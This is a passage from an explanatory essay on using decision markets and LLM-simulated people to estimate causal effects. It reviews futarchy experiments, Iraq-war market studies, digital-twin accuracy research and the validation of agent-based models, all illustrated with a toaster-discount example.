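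Unscaled payoffs also make it cheap to buy influence. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a government that settles 1% of its markets at random and otherwise follows the higher price, say, 80% of the time. A bad contractor that kept its own price highest would win the contract through the unsettled markets 79% of the time, but its bets would count only 0.5% of the time, so it could afford to risk about 158 times what the contract is worth. The post concludes that no system of payouts can both reveal causal effects and let anybody act on them. But dividing payoffs by the probability that a bet counts makes the contractor's expected loss as large as in an ordinary market. The theorem in Chen and colleagues also contradicts the post's conclusion, at least for people who judge each trade separately, as the theorem assumes.

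It matters a lot which bets count. If the firm decides by coin flip 5% of the time but settles all its bets in the usual way, the prices hardly move, from 40% and 60% to about 41% and 59%. Hanson has proposed randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve, because skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. Suppose the appliance managers cancel one in 20 of the discounts they have decided on, and full-price bets count only after such a cancellation. Demand is weak in 80% of those cases, so the full-price contract trades at 30%. The discount contract trades at 40%, and the difference is the correct 10 points. Managers learn from this whether discounts help in the years when they want to offer one, but not whether they would help in other years.

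None of this works on people who won't cooperate. A commenter on the post *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* points out that someone who wants to know how a lawsuit by Apple would turn out can't make Apple sue at random. Similarly, the appliance firm can't make its rival decide at random whether to undercut it.

Chen and colleagues offer a way to avoid randomness: ask one expert to recommend an option, and pay the expert according to how it turns out. But the firm then loses everyone else's knowledge. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises a related result by Oesterheld and Conitzer, that when advice determines the action, an adviser can be induced to report honestly only the expected value of the recommended action. The managers might learn that they have a 55% chance with the discount, but not that they have a 45% chance without it, which they need to know to work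 out what the discount adds.

### Events that do the work of a coin

Chance sometimes all but settles a decision without anyone arranging it. Hanson has suggested markets on the effects of electing a president in which bets count only if the vote is very close, so that the winner is nearly a matter of luck. Dynomight likes this but notes that close elections can differ from clear ones. If one candidate would refuse to accept a narrow defeat, a narrow win for the opponent might bring riots that a clear win wouldn't, and the opponent would look more dangerous than they are.

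Economists call an event an instrument if it changes a decision without affecting the outcome in any other way. Suppose a supplier gives out rebates by lottery, and winning one raises the firm's chance of discounting by 60 percentage points. If conditional markets put the chance of meeting the target 6 points higher with the rebate than without, the discount's effect is 6/0.6, or 10 points.

The firm doesn't have to make any decisions at random, but it does have to find such a lottery. The rebate must also affect sales only through the discount. If the firm spent some of the money on advertising, the estimate would be too high. This method also magnifies small pricing errors. An error of 4 points in the difference between the two prices becomes an error of almost 7 points in the estimated effect of the discount, which is most of the effect the managers are trying to measure.

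Other partial remedies are easier to arrange. Traders can bet on what a company's share price will be in two years if it fires its chief executive this month, so that a later fall in the shares can't be the cause of the firing. But a hidden cause could still produce both, as in Dynomight's example of a spiteful new owner who would fire the chief executive and then wreck the company.

The firm could also open separate markets for weak and strong demand, much as an AI forecaster can make a separate forecast for each combination of facts. But someone has to define weak demand in advance. With ten such factors, traders would also have to tie up money in about a thousand markets, almost all of which would end in refunds.

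### What traders expected from a war

Nobody could have randomised the decision to invade Iraq in 2003, but people did bet on it. TradeSports, an online exchange, offered contracts that paid out if Saddam Hussein was out of office by a certain date. In *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (2003), the economists Andrew Leigh, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz used the price of these "Saddam securities" to track the chance of war, and compared it with oil and share prices.

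When the chance of war rose by 10 percentage points, oil rose by about $1 a barrel, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fell by about 1.5%. Scaling these changes up from no chance of war to certainty implies that war would add about $10 to the price of a barrel of oil and take about 15% off share prices. Oil futures prices suggested that the rise in oil prices would soon fade. Prices of share options implied a substantial chance of a much larger fall in share prices.

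These estimates depend on the contract being a good stand-in for war, although Saddam could also have lost power through exile or a coup. They also assume that the chance of war moved oil and share prices, and that nothing else moved all three. That is reasonable for news from the weapons inspectors, which had little to do with American profits except through the war, but less so for news about the war's likely cost. A report that Iraq was well defended might have made an invasion less likely while making investors fear one more. Multiplying the effect of a 10-point change in the chance of war by ten also assumes that each such change had the same effect.

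The invasion began on March 20. Between March 12 and March 21, oil fell by more than a quarter and the S&P 500 rose by more than a tenth. By mid-March war was almost certain, and prices already included most of the damage that traders expected from it. That week they learned that the war would probably be short, so the price changes don't refute the estimates. Nobody saw what oil and shares would have cost in 2003 without an invasion, so the estimates can't be checked. They were still a reasonable account of what investors expected at the time, which a government could have used before the invasion. They didn't measure how many people would die or how long the occupation would last.

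### Markets that made the decision

After the coin test, traders on Manifold used a decision market to play rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who locked in a move before each round. Traders then bet on whether Manifold would win the best-of-seven match if it played rock, paper or scissors, and Manifold played the move with the highest price. The traders won 4–3. Somebody picking moves at random would win such a match about half the time, so the result mainly shows that people can run a working decision market.

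Optimism, which runs a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, tried futarchy on real grants in the spring of 2025. Traders using play money forecast how much each candidate project would increase deposits on Optimism's network if it got a grant. The five projects with the highest forecasts each received 100,000 Optimism tokens, and Optimism's usual grants council made its own picks for comparison. The projects the traders picked grew by far less than the traders had forecast.

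Optimism could check these forecasts because it funded the projects, but the traders forecast only how the projects would do with a grant, not without one. A project that was going to grow anyway could therefore beat one that needed the money. The dollar value of deposits also rises and falls with cryptocurrency prices, whoever gets a grant.

MetaDAO goes further and uses real-money markets to make its decisions. It is a decentralized organization, governed through software by holders of a digital token. Other organizations also use its system. For each proposal, people trade the token in two markets. Trades in the "pass" market stand only if the proposal passes, and trades in the "fail" market stand only if it fails. If the token's price is sufficiently higher in the "pass" market over the trading period, the proposal passes and the software reverses the trades in the "fail" market.

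*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) describes this as a general feature of futarchy. When a market's prices lead to a policy being rejected, the exchange closes that market because its condition can no longer be met. The paper also warns that a handful of people may end up deciding what the market measures, even if all the token holders approve the arrangement.

MetaDAO's prices are even harder to check than Optimism's because the winning trades don't settle against a result such as sales or deposits. Traders keep the tokens they bought, and if the token later rises, this may be because the proposal was good or because cryptocurrencies rose in general. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, though hostile to the idea, suggests that futarchy may suit crypto because a token's value depends mostly on what people think of it. If approving a proposal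 makes buyers more confident, the token rises. That may satisfy someone who plans to sell soon, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to know whether the project will work.

Prices are easiest to check when the decision is to shut something down. In 2025, traders approved closing mtnCapital, an investment fund that had raised its money through MetaDAO, and returning what was left to the token holders. Anyone could estimate what a token would be worth if the proposal passed, by dividing the fund's remaining money by the number of tokens. No one knows what a token would have been worth if the fund had continued.

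## Whether simulated people respond to changes as real people do

Unlike mtnCapital's traders, the operators of a simulation can try both options. Researchers check the difference between the two runs against the result of a randomised trial.

Many accuracy figures for simulated people come from a weaker test, which compares their average answers with those of real people. As the earlier toaster example showed, a simulator can be fairly close at both prices and still get the effect of the discount wrong. It can also get the effect right while being far off at both prices. If 30% of real shoppers buy at full price and 35% at the discount, a simulator that predicts 50% and 55% is 20 points too high each time but correctly predicts the 5-point increase.

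Comparing groups of people doesn't test the effect of a change. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its simulation gets the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. That is useful for describing a market, but a firm that knows pensioners buy more toasters than students doesn't know how either group would respond to a $6 discount.

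Even scoring a simulator's prediction for each shopper hardly helps to detect errors in how it responds to a discount. If it gives discounted shoppers a 30% chance of buying when the true chance is 35%, the error adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to an average Brier score that would be about 0.23 anyway. The simulator could easily offset this by predicting slightly better which shoppers like the product.

### What 85% means

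The best-known accuracy figure in the field is 85%, from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the study behind Simile's digital twins. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. To make each twin, the researchers gave a language model one person's transcript and told it to imitate that person. The twins and the people then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, and the people answered them again two weeks later.

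The twins chose the same answer as the people they imitated 68.85% of the time, and the people repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins a score of 85%. The division is reasonable, because nobody should expect a twin to predict answers that people themselves change within two weeks. But other methods also score well on this scale. Twins that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, and picking answers at random would score 33%.

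The survey didn't test responses to a change, so the researchers also ran five published experiments on both people and twins. They measured each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. The table labels each experiment with the names of its original authors.

| Experiment | Effect among people | Effect among twins | Twins' effect as a multiple |
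|---|---|---|---|
| Ames and Fiske | 9.45 | 12.59 | 1.3 |
| Cooney and others | 0.40 | 1.48 | 3.7 |
| Halevy and Halali | 0.90 | 2.98 | 3.3 |
| Rai and others | 0.04 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| Schilke and others | 0.33 | 2.97 | 9.0 |

Four of the five effects were statistically significant among people, and the same four were significant among twins. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.98. Without the experiment in the top row, it falls to about 0.75, and four experiments are too few to establish much. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the simulated effects are the right size, so it would be 1 even if every simulated effect were exactly five times too large.

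A revised version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026, and adds twins built from survey answers. The outlier is gone, and effects among people now range from 0.04 to 0.90. For twins built from both interviews and surveys, the correlation is still 0.92. But in the median experiment, the effect among these twins is 4.9 times the effect among people, and for twins built from demographics alone it is 8.2 times.

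An error of that size could easily reverse the appliance firm's decision. If 30% of shoppers buy at $30, every 100 shoppers bring in $900. If a cut to $24 raises the share to 33%, revenue falls to $792. A simulator that magnified this three-point effect fivefold would predict a 45% share and revenue of $1,080, so the managers would choose a discount that loses them money.

### Effects averaged over many people

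Much larger collections of experiments provide firmer evidence on whether simulations can at least rank effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer as Americans who had seen each version of the material, then compared the average answers between versions. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and predicted them at least as well as human forecasters did.

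If real and simulated effects both roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.85 means the simulation would pick the larger of two effects about 82% of the time. That is good enough to be useful, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

*Nature* has since published a version led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, which covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It makes a more modest claim about human forecasters, that GPT-4 was about as accurate as their pooled predictions. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, commented that the study suggests models can predict many experiments "surprisingly well". However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of effects.

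The high correlation probably overstates how well the method would work for a firm comparing similar options. Across 70 experiments on different subjects, some effects will be much larger than others, which makes them easy to rank. Ranking the effects of six discounts on the same toaster would be harder. The *Nature* version also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large projects that test many treatments at once. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

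Simulations do worse when the effect of a change depends on another factor. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A discount would involve an interaction if, for example, it attracted bargain hunters but put off loyal customers who took it as a sign of poor quality. This is a problem for companies that sell simulations to customers who want to pick out small groups, because predicting which group a discount will work on means predicting an interaction.

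Newer work supports trusting the direction of a simulated effect more than its size. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments on individual and group decisions with simulated participants. Their responses changed in the same directions as real people's, but the size of the change could be wrong. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

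### Predicting particular people

Results look much worse for predicting individuals. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and finances. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of those people and compared their responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

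A twin's accuracy on each question depends on how far its answer is from the real person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.833.

| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with all 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Twin with demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
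| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of extra answers did not significantly change accuracy, but they improved the correlation. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, a correlation of 0.20 means a twin could identify about 56% of the time which of two customers likes a product more.

Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. They took one person at a time and compared answers across questions, while Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared answers across people. Nearly every customer would rate a working toaster 7 and one that catches fire 1. A simulator that gave everyone those two answers would score very well across questions, but it wouldn't show how customers differ, which a firm needs to know when deciding whom to send a voucher.

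People are also hard to predict. Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model on the same background data plus up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had no real answers to the new questions, did as well as that model did with about 180.

The revised version of Park and colleagues' paper addresses some of this criticism. Twins built only from demographic data agreed more often with a generic simulation than with the person they represented, as Peng and colleagues had found. Twins built from both interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. So richer data and a newer model can make twins more individual, at least on a general social survey.

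The appliance firm doesn't need accurate predictions for each customer to set a single price, because errors about particular customers may cancel out in the average effect. But individual accuracy determines how much twins can add to a real trial. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when adding model predictions to human data makes an experiment's estimates more precise.

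Suppose that twins of 10,000 customers predict that 46% would buy at the discount, and the firm offers the discount to 500 of the real customers. The twins of those 500 predict that 45% will buy, but only 30% do. Subtracting this 15-point error from 46% gives a corrected estimate of 31%. This correction works even if the twins are badly biased. How much precision the twins add depends on r, the correlation between their answers and real ones. Even an unlimited number of twins would reduce the number of real customers needed by only a fraction r². At a correlation of 0.20, that is 4%, so the firm would still need 480 customers to get the precision that 500 would give without twins.

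*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) separates these two standards, using 12 experimental comparisons from the same panel that Peng and colleagues used. Twins can match a treatment's average effect and still carry too little information about individuals to replace many human participants.

### Results the models may already have read

Some of Peng and colleagues' studies were experiments, so they also show whether twins react to changes as people do. These are some of the results:

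| What the researchers changed | Real people | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled people in a green energy plan by default | More chose the plan | No effect |
| Made organ donation the default | No effect | Strong effect |
| Added a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others | More chose the better option | No effect |
| Reminded people to think about accuracy before sharing news | No reliable effect | Better at telling true stories from false ones |
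| Gave a luxury product a digital certificate | Valued it more | No effect |
| Had people write about gratitude or a lack of control | Changed how they felt | Changed it more |

A shop using a decoy might put a slightly worse toaster, at the same price, next to the one it wants to sell. Managers who tested this on the twins would have concluded that it doesn't work.

The effect of organ-donation defaults is a famous result in behavioural science, and earlier research had also found that accuracy reminders work. In both cases the twins reproduced the published finding, but the real participants didn't. Peng and colleagues suspect leakage, in which a model's answers reflect studies in its training data. In the green-energy experiment, which they describe as a novel design, the twins didn't show an effect that real people did.

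In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings became significantly less similar to people's, though the size of the change varied between models. A simulator that depends on familiar wording could look accurate on a published experiment and still fail on the firm's own advertisement.

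Leakage can't explain all the success. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4's correlations stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended. The models have evidently learned something general about how Americans answer survey questions. But the five experiments in Park and colleagues' study all came from published papers, and replicating a famous experiment is weak evidence that a simulator will work on a new one.

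### When people have to act

In most of these tests, people only answered questions. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. In the revised paper, the interview-based twins' predictions were off by an average of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave the same error, so the two-hour life-story interviews hadn't made the predictions more accurate. There was room for improvement, since participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later.

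Park proposes training models on experiments to remedy this. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, which he co-wrote with three others, introduced SocSci210, the collection of 210 experiments described earlier. On studies outside the training data, its strongest model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's. This is a real gain, but the figure measures how well the model matches the answers in each condition, not how well it predicts the differences between conditions.

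Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, add that models with about one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, achieve much of the accuracy of such trained models. They think these models' accuracy comes from predicting results within families of closely related studies, which is little evidence of how well they would predict the effects of a new intervention in a new population.

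Their own test used two field trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, in Sweden and rural Ghana. Official records showed who got vaccinated, so the results didn't depend on what people said they would do. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised first-dose vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in the part of the trial that the researchers held back for testing. They trained four open models on eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys, then asked for the effect of the payment. The models' answers were 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

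GPT-4o, without any extra training, estimated the effect at 4.2 points, the same figure as in the published study. The study came out before GPT-4o was trained and may have been in its training data, so the match may not be a real prediction. However, the Swedish trial is in the public training data of OLMo 2, one of the open models, and OLMo 2 still got the effect wrong.

The researchers then trained the models on a pilot, a randomly chosen fifth of the trial. This made predicted vaccination rates much more realistic, but the predicted effects reflected chance variation in the pilot. In Sweden, the payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points in the pilot, and the models trained on it predicted 1.6 to 2.8. In Ghana, vaccination varied so much between villages that the larger of two cash payments appeared to reduce it by 6.9 points in the pilot, although the payment raised it by 11.2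 points in the test sample.

The table gives each forecast's typical error across all the treatments in a trial, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| The pilot's own results | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| Assuming no treatment has any effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Largest error that chance would usually produce | 3.5 | 14.3 |

So the models did about as well as someone who assumed that nothing works. The last row limits what we can conclude from this, because trials of this size can rule out a model that is wrong by 40 points but can't distinguish one that predicts small effects correctly from one that predicts none.

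In Sweden, the models trained on the pilot were fairly good at predicting which individuals would get vaccinated, reducing squared error by 15–17%, but they missed most of the payment's effect. A simple statistical model using four questions about vaccine attitudes predicted individuals just as well and costs almost nothing to run.

None of the models in this test was among the best of late 2026, and better ones might do better. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports more success with asking models for the outcomes of field experiments. Accuracy was about 78% over 276 experiments, according to *The AI interviewer*. But that average may not apply to the one new discount whose effect a firm wants to predict.

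### Auctions with the right order and the wrong bids

Auctions allow a more exact test, because theory gives the best bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so people should bid what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so people should bid less. With n bidders whose valuations are spread evenly from zero upwards, the best bid is (n − 1)/n of what the item is worth to the bidder. With five bidders, someone who values a toaster at $30 should bid $24.

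Real bidders depart from these rules in well-known ways. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed human behaviour from the summaries reported in published experiments. In comparable settings, people's bids differed from the best bid by an average of 24.8% of its expected level in first-price auctions, but only 5.6% in second-price ones. They then ran five language models through seven auction settings, telling each bidder what the item was worth to it and instructing it to maximise profit.

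GPT-4o's errors were larger than people's in five of the seven settings and much smaller in clock auctions, where the price rises until bidders drop out. The models' errors were often in the opposite direction from people's, too. In second-price auctions, people tend to bid more than the item is worth to them, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small model Llama-3-8B mostly bid less. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid as people do.

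GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all made larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. Shah and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ranking of five auction formats with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. GPT-4o scored 0.60, which means its ranking matched the human order for eight of the ten pairs.

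Simulated bidders on a version of eBay also responded to a rule change in the same direction as real bidders. When auctions had a fixed closing time, the simulated bidders placed 63% of the decisive bids in the last period. When late bids extended the auction, that share was 7%. Real bidders also bid late more often on eBay, which used a fixed closing time, than on early Amazon, which extended its auctions. A seller could have used the simulation to learn which rule encourages last-minute bidding, but not what price to expect.

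GPT-5-mini, the most capable bidder, was a poor stand-in for people. It reasons at length before answering and bid almost exactly as theory recommends, so it made too few errors to show which auctions people find difficult. Llama-3-8B made many errors, but it tended to do worse in the auctions that people find easier.

Other tests have also found that simulated people are too rational. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reports that language-model agents state their true preferences far more often than people do in comparable systems for assigning places. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, richer personal data reduced seven of eight kinds of distortion, but not the excessive rationality in the money games. Better models may therefore not simulate people more accurately unless someone trains them to make human mistakes.

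### Too little variety

Simulated people also resemble one another too much. In a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) finds that they exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. In Peng and colleagues' studies, twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' revised study, the spread of answers was 70% of the human spread for demographic twins and 87% for those with both interviews and surveys.

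Simulated people who vary too little can distort an effect even when their average is exactly right. Suppose each shopper has a limit on what they would pay for a toaster and buys if the price is below it. These limits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $8 among real shoppers and $4 among simulated ones. The table shows how many buy at $30 and at $24.

| Average limit | Real shoppers | Simulated shoppers |
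|---|---|---|
| $28 | 40% at $30, 69% at $24 | 31% at $30, 84% at $24 |
| $40 | 89% at $30, 98% at $24 | 99% at $30, 100% at $24 |

With an average limit of $28, the discount gets another 29% of real shoppers to buy but another 53% of simulated ones, because so many simulated limits lie between the two prices. With an average of $40, it gets another 8% of real shoppers to buy and almost no simulated ones. The same fault can make a discount look much more effective than it is, or almost useless.

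The narrower spread of simulated answers also inflates Cohen's d directly, because d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. If the spread in the experiments was 70% of the real one, d would be only about 1.4 times too large. Demographic twins overestimated the median effect by a factor of 8.2, so they must also have reacted too strongly, unless their answers varied much less in the experiments than in the survey.

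### Effects worth acting on

The evidence best supports using simulations to predict the direction and rough ranking of average effects when people read something and answer questions about it. If the appliance firm has 20 slogans, a simulation is a reasonable way to choose five for a real trial. This method will sometimes eliminate the best slogan, as would asking a panel of marketing experts.

The discount is a harder case because the managers already know that a lower price will sell more toasters, so they would learn nothing new from a simulation that only got the direction right. They need to know whether cutting the price from $30 to $24 would raise the number sold by more than 25%, because otherwise revenue would fall. That depends on the size of an effect on actual purchases, and simulations have done badly at predicting both effect sizes and real behaviour. The evidence that they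 can predict how effects differ between kinds of customer is also weak, as it is for tricks such as decoys, which work because people aren't perfectly rational.

In Park and colleagues' original five experiments, the simulated effects were between 1.3 and 9 times as large as the real ones, so dividing every simulated effect by five wouldn't correct the exaggeration. A firm could run several discount trials of its own to measure how much its simulator overstates the effect of toaster discounts, but those trials would already give it real evidence about discounts.

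## Whether the causal steps in a simulation can be trusted

A discount trial would show the managers how many more toasters they sell at the lower price, but not why. Simulation is supposed to be good at supplying the reasons. But a simulation can reach the right outcome by the wrong steps, and comparing its totals with the firm's records won't reveal the mistake.

### Two explanations for one bad year

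Suppose the firm sold 100,000 toasters in a year at $28. The next year it raised the price to $30, a rival opened shops in half of the firm's towns, and sales fell to 90,000. Two teams build simulations that both reproduce the second year's sales exactly. In one, the higher price puts off 10,000 buyers and the rival attracts nobody. In the other, shoppers don't care about the extra $2, but 10,000 of them go to the rival.

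The managers then ask what would happen if they cut the price back to $28. In the price simulation, sales return to 100,000 and revenue rises from $2.7 million to $2.8 million. In the rival simulation, sales stay at 90,000 and revenue falls to $2.52 million.

The firm's sales totals can't separate the effect of the price from the effect of the rival, because both changed at the same time. The totals show only that the two effects add up to 10,000 lost sales, so a simulation that attributes 3,000 to the price and 7,000 to the rival fits them as well as any other split with the same sum. To choose between the simulations, the managers need evidence about something the simulations predict differently.

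| Check | Price simulation | Rival simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention: cut the price in some shops, chosen at random | Sales there recover | Sales there stay the same |
| Intermediate measurement: ask lost customers what they did | They kept their old toasters | They bought from the rival |
| New setting: look at towns where the rival has no shop | Sales fell by 10% | Sales didn't fall |

The intervention is the most informative of these tests. In a third simulation, shoppers who think $30 is too much go to the rival if it has a shop in their town, and otherwise pay the $30. As in the rival simulation, the lost customers are now shopping at the rival's, and sales hold steady in towns without it. But in this simulation, cutting the price brings the customers back. Managers who had only interviewed customers and compared towns would wrongly conclude that a price cut wouldn't help.

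The other checks still matter because the reasons affect what the firm should do next. If the third simulation is right, the firm should cut the price only in towns where the rival has a shop. If sales were originally split evenly between towns with and without a rival shop, this would bring in $2.9 million.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is necessary, since other mechanisms may produce the same pattern. Critics of Thomas Schelling's segregation model, for example, object that it makes segregation look like a natural result of people's preferences and leaves out structural racism and redlining, the refusal to lend in Black neighbourhoods. If redlining had segregated a city, banning it could change the city,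 but the ban would have no effect in Schelling's model, even if the model had produced an identical map.

### What researchers check

Validation means finding out how well a model represents the real thing. Larooij and Törnberg use a standard from the simulation expert Robert Sargent, that a model's output should be accurate enough for its intended purpose. A simulation meant for setting prices must therefore get the effects of price changes right.

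Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact and are meant to represent human behaviour. In 12 studies, the main check was to have people or other language models judge the simulation, often on how believable the agents were. In 14, researchers mainly checked whether the results resembled a well-known social pattern, such as the formation of echo chambers, and in 12 they mainly compared the simulation with human data. Some studies fell into more than one group. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that even the most rigorous checks didn't adequately show that a model was fit for its purpose.

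When a simulation reproduces a known pattern, that is particularly weak evidence that its mechanism is right, because modellers usually get the idea for the mechanism from the pattern. Agent-based models also have so many adjustable parts that they can match almost any data. Researchers who tried to replicate the older models almost never succeeded, and some published findings turned out to come from software bugs.

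Language models make agents less crude, but they also make validation harder. A model's training data may describe the events it is supposed to simulate, so a realistic epidemic or social network might come from memorized text instead of the agents' interactions. Interacting agents can also exaggerate real effects, as single simulated respondents do. In one simulation of Reddit, agents followed earlier votes on a comment more strongly than people do.

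Progress since that review has been slow. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still describes methods for validating these simulations as being at an early stage, though it mentions work that links them to explicit causal models. In this approach, researchers state in advance which factors influence which, and can then test those links formally. The appliance firm would write down the possibilities, that price affects sales directly, through its effect on the rival, or both, and design runs to distinguish them. The runs would still show cause and effect only among simulated shoppers.

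Another difficulty is that a simulation may leave out facts that would still hold in the situation it simulates. *Can simulations aid counterfactual reasoning?* (Gan, 2025) compares the logic of simulations with that of ordinary "what if" statements. "If the vehicle had slowed down, snow would have been white" is usually considered true, because slowing down changes nothing about snow. But we wouldn't expect a simulation of a vehicle slowing down to contain white snow unless somebody had put it there.

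The same gap can affect business decisions. When the managers ask what would have happened at $28, they mean last year as it was, including a port strike that left shelves half empty in December. A simulation includes the strike only if its designers thought of it. If they left it out, simulated sales at $28 might be higher than the firm could have achieved, even if every simulated shopper reacted to the price exactly as a real one would.

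Gan also considers what happens when the "if" part is true. If the firm did raise its price, what followed is on record, but a simulation given the same price rise can end differently. Gan concludes that a simulation is reliable for counterfactual reasoning only if it has adequate ways of judging which worlds are similar to ours, which facts are relevant to which others, and which assumptions can hold together. Language models may help judge relevance, since their training data covers many subjects, but the designers still have to decide how much of last year to include in the simulation.

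### Forrester's cities and the appeal of knobs

Jay Forrester's simulations show how persuasive a mechanism can be before anyone has tested it. Before simulating the whole planet, he simulated a city and concluded that four well-meant programmes (jobs for the unemployed, training, federal money and cheap housing) made poor neighbourhoods worse. In the simulation, as Recht recounts, cheap homes attracted more people than the city had jobs for, the crowding made the city less attractive, and richer residents stayed away.

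Forrester said his simulations confirmed and explained what had been happening in American cities for decades. But cities might also build cheap housing because they are already declining, and housing programmes and decline would then appear together in the same records. Recht suggests that the simulation matched Forrester's politics, and says its predictions about cities failed.

Recht also worries more generally about how people come to trust such models. He draws on the historian Kevin Baker, who argues that interaction was central to their appeal. Once a model has knobs and switches, users can try out different worlds, and the model starts to feel real. Baker says designers often created this effect on purpose. Forrester's work on cities eventually led to the game *SimCity*.

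A manager who changes the price 20 times and sees simulated shoppers respond sensibly each time has learned how the simulation behaves, but doesn't yet know whether real shoppers would respond the same way.

Recht reports that most students in his forecasting seminar were comfortable with using simulated respondents to generate training data for a prediction system. If a shop's product recommendations increase sales in a randomised test, it doesn't matter whether the simulated plumbers and teachers behind them were realistic. He objects to concluding from that success that simulated people explain real ones. The distinction is sensible, but a successful test does give some support to the reasoning behind the recommendations, particularly if that reasoning also predicted which ones would fail.

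Forrester replied that policymakers always decide with models, and that the usual alternative to a computer model is a mental one. The assumptions in a mental model are hidden, and people are bad at following feedback in their heads, as when a measure to relieve crowding attracts more people. Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modelling, argued similarly in his 2008 essay "Why Model?" that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model, so the only choice is whether to write it down. Once the assumptions are explicit, other people can study them, change them and see which ones the result depends on.

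A good reason to write assumptions down is that other people can then dispute them. Forrester's critics could challenge the step from cheap housing to overcrowding because he had published it, while a mayor acting on a hunch might never have mentioned it. But an assumption that people can inspect may still be unchecked. The argument is also weaker for language-model agents, because their most important assumptions, about how people react, are in a neural network that nobody can read like a diagram.

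Epstein also pointed out that explaining something is different from predicting it. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, but it doesn't let anyone predict when the next one will happen. So a poor forecasting record doesn't prove that a mechanism is wrong. But geologists had plenty of other evidence that plates move, whereas most of the evidence for many social simulations is that they match past events.

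Later checks of *The Limits to Growth* show how little a match with real data can settle. In 2008 Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared 30 years of data with the book's scenarios and found that the data fitted the "standard run", which ends in collapse around the middle of this century. Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise with newer data in 2021 and found that two other scenarios fitted best. In one, pollution causes a collapse, while in the other, new technology softens the decline.

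Turner's and Herrington's results are evidence against the claim that events have already refuted the book. But they don't confirm its account of what limits growth, because the scenarios had barely diverged by the time of the comparison. A government would want to know which scenario the world is in, because running out of resources and poisoning the environment call for different policies.

### Agents in conversation and in markets

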